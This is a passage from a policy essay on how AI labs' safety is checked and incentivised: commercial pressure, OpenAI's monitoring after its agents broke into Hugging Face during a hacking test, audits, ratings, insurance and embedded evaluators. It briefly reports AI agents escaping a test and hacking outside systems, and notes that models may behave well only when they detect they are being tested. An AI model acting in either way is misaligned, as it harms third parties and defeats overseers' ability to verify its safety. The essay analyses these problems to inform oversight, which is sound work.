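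Commercial pressure best explains the change, and Anthropic's stated reason essentially describes that pressure. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI need ever better models to justify the valuations they hope to get when they sell shares. Anthropic was not immediately short of cash. Mowshowitz reports that it had spent little of what it raised and had $131 billion on hand by October. But it can pay for the computing it has committed to buy only if its sales keep growing.

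### Whether the change cost Anthropic anything

Customers don't seem to have minded that Anthropic dropped its promise. Claude reached the top of the download charts that same month because the company had refused the Pentagon's terms. The refusal was front-page news and easy to understand, whereas the dropped promise was in a long policy document and concerned something Anthropic might have done in the future.

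Investors didn't visibly mind either. *Two Anthropics* gives the company's valuation as $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion by February 2026. At the end of May, Fortune reported a record $965 billion. These figures don't show that investors welcomed the change, since revenue was growing very fast. If the change had reduced the company's value by 5%, nobody could have detected the loss while the valuation was growing to two and a half times its February level.

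The effect on staff is harder to judge. Zeki's hiring and departure figures for Anthropic cover 2025, before the change, and its growth rates don't isolate the months after the change. Some researchers who left later in 2026 complained about competition between the labs, but they did not give the February revision as their main reason for leaving. Anthropic knows how many candidates turned it down after the revision and what they said, but it hasn't published this.

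The clearest backlash came nine months later, on 18 November, when the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark.

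The signers included both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster, so they are very unlikely to have shared one standard of safety. They also didn't compare Anthropic with other labs, so the statement isn't evidence that OpenAI or xAI is safer. Anthropic was an easy target partly because it had promised more than others. Critics can't accuse a lab of breaking a promise to pause if it never made one. If they punish labs more for breaking promises than for never making them, lawyers at other labs will advise against making any.

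### What OpenAI spent after a public failure

OpenAI's largest known safety costs of 2026 followed an embarrassing incident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Then on 7 August, internal tests of the then-unreleased Astra gave such strong results that the company couldn't rule out a "critical" level of cyber risk under its own framework.

*OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the models it was about to release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and attack them to find weaknesses. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. A new monitoring system for the riskiest work adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers,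 and OpenAI said it would not pass this cost on to customers.

OpenAI hasn't said how much of its computing the system covers. If a lab spends $10 billion a year on computing and monitors 30% of it this way, the extra 20% on that portion costs $600 million a year. That is five times the wage discount in the earlier example and more than the total gains from recruitment in that example. This 20% is unrelated to the 20% pledged in 2023, which was for research on future AI, while the monitoring covers models that OpenAI is already training and using.

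OpenAI began training a model more powerful than Astra ten days after announcing these measures, so the pause was shorter than it may have sounded. Anthropic said in August that it saw no need to slow down, although it too took steps to pause some training.

The simple reputation model does not explain this spending well, because it assumes that customers who discover carelessness leave for good, so a lab that has been found out has nothing left to protect. OpenAI evidently believed it could win back trust or keep the customers who hadn't left. Expensive precautions make more sense on that assumption, particularly when the company announces what they cost.

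OpenAI had other reasons too. An agent that can break out of a test can damage the lab's own systems, so some of the monitoring is ordinary self-protection. The framework may also have had an effect, since Astra's results brought OpenAI close to a threshold it had written down in advance. This is probably the best evidence so far that such documents can change what a lab does, but it is weak because the break-in came only weeks earlier and would have pushed OpenAI in the same direction.

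California and Delaware also had power over OpenAI. When they allowed it to restructure, they obtained 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has followed the restructuring. The campaign considers the most important concession to be a requirement that OpenAI's directors consider only the company's mission, not its profits, when deciding questions of safety and security. Directors who had ignored the break-in would have struggled to show that they had met this requirement.

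California sued anyway in November, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The suit came three months after the pause and can't have caused it, but OpenAI's lawyers must have known in August that a lawsuit was possible. Fear of legal action and the need to repair its reputation together explain the spending better than recruitment does, though the public record isn't enough to distinguish those two motives from OpenAI's own alarm at what its agents had done.

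Other labs have a stake in the outcome. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus about serious incidents involving any lab's most advanced AI, even if its own models are not to blame (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). A ruling against OpenAI would give all of them a stronger reason to take precautions. It could also discourage some hidden safety work, because an engineer's written warning that a test was unsafe would help a court decide that the lab had foreseen the harm.

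## How audits, ratings and insurance could make safety checkable

Outsiders mostly learn that a lab has been careless from accidents, leaks and resignations, which may come late or not at all. An expert with access to the lab's records could look for carelessness every year. In the earlier reputation example, a lab that saved 6 a year by skimping needed a premium of 67 to stay honest when outsiders had a 1% yearly chance of finding out. If an auditor also inspected the lab each year and had a 30% chance of catching it skimping, the combined chance would be about 31%, and the premium needed would fall to about 2.2. If outsiders also wrongly condemned careful labs 5% of the time, the premium needed would rise to about 3.8.

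Even an auditor who usually misses safety problems can make a large difference if customers or recruits hear about the findings and believe them. Whether they do depends on who pays the auditor, how much the lab lets the auditor see, and whether anyone can measure the risk.

### When a certificate pays for itself

Building a better AI model may not be worthwhile for a firm, even if an honest certificate would prove that the model was better. In *AI as a Credence Good*, Zhang, Li and Bao (2026) study two firms that each choose whether to sell a good model or a poor one. The good model makes fewer errors, which is worth v to each user, but it is slower, which reduces its value to each user by ℓ. It also costs the firm c more per user to supply, plus F to develop. A firm with a good model can buy a certificate, which is always truthful, but only a fraction λ of users understand it. The others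 choose by price and speed.

Users may also prefer one firm for unrelated reasons, such as being used to its software, and t measures how strong those reasons are. If only one firm sells a good model, its profit is

(3t + λv − ℓ − c)²/(18t) − F − K,

where K is the cost of the certificate. If both sell poor models, each earns t/2. A firm can therefore gain by being the first to offer a good model only if λv is greater than ℓ + c.

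Zhang and colleagues let the firm choose how much to spend on certification, and more spending raises λ. In a simpler example, the certificate always costs 0.1, with t = 10, v = 20, ℓ = 2, c = 6 and F = 2, and profits and fixed costs are averaged over all users. Each firm earns 5 if both sell poor models and 3 if both sell good ones.

| Users who understand the certificate | Profit of the only good firm | Profit of its poor rival | What the firms choose |
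|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.9 | 5.0 | Both sell poor models |
| 70% | 5.1 | 3.2 | One sells a good model, the other a poor one |
| 100% | 7.7 | 1.8 | Both sell good models |

At 70%, the certificate separates the good model from the poor one. The good firm earns slightly more than 5, and its rival would earn less by copying it. At 40%, neither firm develops a good model, although users and firms together would gain 3.9 if one did. Zhang and colleagues call this a "quality trap".

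They compare three solutions. Clearer, standardised certificates would raise the share of users who understand them. A ban on poor models would also work, and in this example would do more good than harm, but it would stop people from using a fast, cheap model for trivial tasks. Liability would work even if no users understood the certificates. In the example, making firms pay 6 per user for the extra harm a poor model does has the same effect on their choices as raising the share of users who understand the certificates from 40% to 70%.

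Their model suits everyday reliability better than catastrophic risk, because in it the user gets the whole benefit of a good AI system. If most of the benefit went to strangers, and users valued it at only 5 instead of 20, λv couldn't exceed ℓ + c, which is 8, even if every user understood the certificate. The model also depends on somebody being able to issue a truthful certificate.

### What an auditor can see

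*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes how outside experts might check a lab's claims. Auditors would get secure access to confidential information and examine the whole company instead of a single model. A lab may keep its best-known product under tight control while its staff use a more capable model with fewer safeguards, so even an accurate audit of the product could give a misleading picture of the lab.

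Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit. Their cost estimates are, by their own account, very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | What it can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, obvious failures of safeguards | Gaps between paperwork and practice, undisclosed models | $300,000–600,000 |
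| 2 | Months | Sloppy practice, selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Most corner-cutting, large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

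They recommend the first level for every developer near the front of the field, and the second as a near-term goal for the leaders. At the time of writing, they considered the third level very difficult and the fourth infeasible.

The loss of secrecy and staff time is a bigger obstacle to audits than the price. For a lab that spends $10 billion a year on computing, a $5 million annual audit would equal 0.05% of that spending. Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in demand for audits.

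METR's September test of Claude Opus 5.5 shows how little a brief check can cover. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model and received no payment, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary. METR looked at whether the model could speed up AI research, but did not assess its alignment or try to verify that Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to test models during development itself, but the argument is sound. A lab's staff use a model for months before customers do, and the model can cause harm in that time.

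### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Labs had already begun to give outside evaluators more access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. In September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators continuously, with access like an employee's.

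On 18 September, Anthropic announced the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner in embedded evaluation. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in their trust in the technology.

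Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a METR team had begun work under the new arrangement by 15 October. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with Hugging Face. The METR team had six people, and Anthropic could not veto publication of their conclusions, according to the French news report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings.

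On 5 November METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from mid-August to late October, and about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers about the redactions.

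The same team checked what Anthropic had told the public in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public report with the private version that METR read. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its private central estimate was just below two and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

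METR found that Anthropic had sounded more certain in public than it was in private, which no customer could have discovered. This is good evidence that access makes misleading statements easier to detect, although the correction came about three months late. METR's reviews can also change what a lab publishes. After reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) said in May that it expected the company to revise the public version as its updated review anticipated.

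Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, lacks independence and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab employees. Gyges wrote in September, and METR's November reports show more independence than this criticism suggests. But the point about authority still holds, because Anthropic can end METR's access. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank can't withdraw its supervisors' access.

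Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't influence the lab's decisions. It proposes that labs make specific safety claims for evaluators to publicly confirm or refute. For example, if a lab claimed that its monitors covered every internal use of a model, an evaluator could look for uses the monitors missed.

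### Who chooses and pays the auditor

METR avoids one conflict of interest by working unpaid, but a small nonprofit team can't examine every lab indefinitely. A larger system will need funding, and under most current proposals the lab being examined would pay.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the leading version, in which a government decides what safety outcomes it wants and licenses private verifiers, who compete to certify that labs meet those outcomes. Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the 2019 paper on cooperation between labs, developed an early form of the idea. Its supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than the labs do and that fixed rules soon go out of date. They say private verifiers are closer to the technology and can keep their standards current.

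Federal and state lawmakers have taken this up. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal officials. A California bill that would have shielded certified labs from some lawsuits failed this session. Connecticut has enacted a pilot program with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

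AI Frontiers objects that labs would typically choose and pay their own verifiers under these schemes. A verifier that fails a lab may lose it as a customer, so verifiers could end up competing to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recognise the problem and say payment should never depend on an audit's result. They add that this isn't enough, because an auditor might still expect to lose future work if its report is harsh. At their third level, someone other than the lab must pay for the audit.

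The best evidence on this comes from a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The state already required these plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, a kind of air pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit.

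For 233 of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers remeasured a random sample of the chimneys to check the auditors' work, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the limit. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, because the regulator was getting accurate reports and could punish the worst polluters.

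The experiment changed assignment, payment and checking together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A regulator could assign and pay AI auditors in the same way, although assignment would not be very random with only a few qualified organisations. Checking their work by repeating measurements would be harder. A second auditor can rerun a benchmark or recount a lab's computing, just as an engineer can measure a chimney's smoke again. But no instrument measures the chance that a model will escape human control, so nobody could tell whether the first auditor had got it wrong.

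Public money can make poor auditing more attractive if governments hand it out carelessly. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a market in which good auditing costs more than it earns. It assumes that AI companies can see how good their auditor is before deciding how safely to behave, but that the government can't. Suppose a good auditor loses 1 and a poor one breaks even. If the government pays both 3, the good auditor earns 2 and the poor one earns 3, so poor auditing still pays better.

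Paying auditors mainly for the violations they catch fails when auditors are good enough to deter violations, because they then have nothing to catch and get no reward. Bova and colleagues instead recommend paying auditors every time unless evidence emerges that they missed something they should have caught. In the example, where good auditors earn 2, poor ones would earn less than that if the government discovered more than a third of their failures. So the government still needs its own people who can spot unsafe behaviour by AI companies.

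### What ratings measure

A rating organisation doesn't need labs' permission to read what they publish, so it can avoid taking their money. The best-known example is the *AI Safety Index* of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. The institute's staff collect evidence on each lab, and outside experts grade the lab in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The overall score is the average of the six grades.

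In the December 2025 edition, which covered eight companies, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers got grades around D. No company scored better than a D for existential safety, which includes plans for keeping control of AI at least as capable as people.

The grades are based mainly on public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. Results from safety benchmarks count towards the grade for current harms, but those tests provide little evidence about rare catastrophes, and some scores rise just because a model is more capable. Suppose a lab has a C (two points) in all six areas. If it publishes a fuller safety framework, describes its governance better and shares more information, it might raise three grades to a B (three points). Its average would rise from 2 to 2.5 without any change to its models.

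Readers may also learn little from a document about how a lab behaves under pressure. In its summer 2025 edition, the institute noted that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. That was useful to know, but it did not settle what OpenAI's safety researchers could tell an outside evaluator, which became the main issue in the dispute over the three dismissals in 2026.

Ratings still help, because few customers will read a dozen safety frameworks or notice when a lab rewrites one. An expert who regularly reads them can expose a promise that a lab has quietly weakened, and almost anyone can understand a letter grade. In the certification model's terms, ratings raise the share of users who understand the evidence but do little to improve the evidence itself. The institute also has a stake in the debate. Its president, Max Tegmark, signed the November statement that called Anthropic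 unsafe, so the reasons for a grade are worth reading along with the letter.

### What an insurance premium can reveal

An insurer loses money if it trusts a careless lab too readily. AI Frontiers therefore proposes that governments require labs to carry liability insurance rather than hire verifiers. Suppose a policy pays $1 billion after a serious accident, and the yearly chance of one is 0.1% at a careful lab and 1% at a careless one. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the careful lab's premium would be $1 million a year and the careless lab's $10 million. If the premiums were public, a customer could compare the two labs without understanding AI.

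Insurance could work well for frequent, modest losses. If many businesses claim for bad advice or leaked data, an insurer soon learns which models cause the most claims. It can inspect a lab before setting the premium and offer a discount for safeguards that have reduced claims elsewhere.

Insurers have little data to learn from when accidents are rare. If five labs each had a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the industry would have one about every 20 years, and by then the models would be very different from today's. An insurer would have to set its premium by judgment, perhaps relying on the same auditors whose work outsiders can't check. A high premium might then reflect only the insurer's uncertainty. Some insurers already exclude AI-related harm from coverage altogether, according to Brundage and colleagues.

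Insurers also limit what they will pay. A $1 billion policy pays the same whether an accident does $1 billion or $1 trillion of damage, so the insurer has no reason to reward a lab for making the worst disasters less severe. Lower premiums may also be too small a reward to matter, because no lab would spend $50 million a year on alignment just to cut its premium by $9 million. A much larger policy would give both the lab and the insurer more reason to care about safety, but one disaster could then bankrupt the insurer, especially if several labs' models shared a fault.

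### What nobody can verify yet

Miles Brundage made a broader case for checkable safety in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, written before the US election of November 2024. He argued that companies and countries will cut more corners if they can't tell whether their rivals are being careful. A lab that could prove it posed no serious danger to others would give its competitors less reason to rush.

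Inspectors visit nuclear weapons sites to check that countries are keeping to treaties, and they inspect chemical factories without exposing trade secrets. Both are encouraging precedents for checking AI developers. Developers also need large numbers of specialised chips, which governments can track. Brundage suggests paying whistleblowers who expose false claims, as American regulators do for financial fraud. A large enough reward could outweigh an employee's fear of dismissal.

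With enough access, an auditor can confirm that a lab ran the tests it promised, gave safety research the computing power it reported and followed its own release rules. It is much harder to show that these precautions were enough. A model may behave well in a test because it detects that it is being tested, and nobody can yet reliably read a model's aims from its internal workings.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are talking about audits before the science is ready. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control, and labs rarely make claims about risk precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. Cotra wants the evidence made public because standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on private judgments. When Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to keep it from competitors, the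 redactions also hid it from researchers who might have found mistakes in METR's reasoning or better ways to measure the risk.
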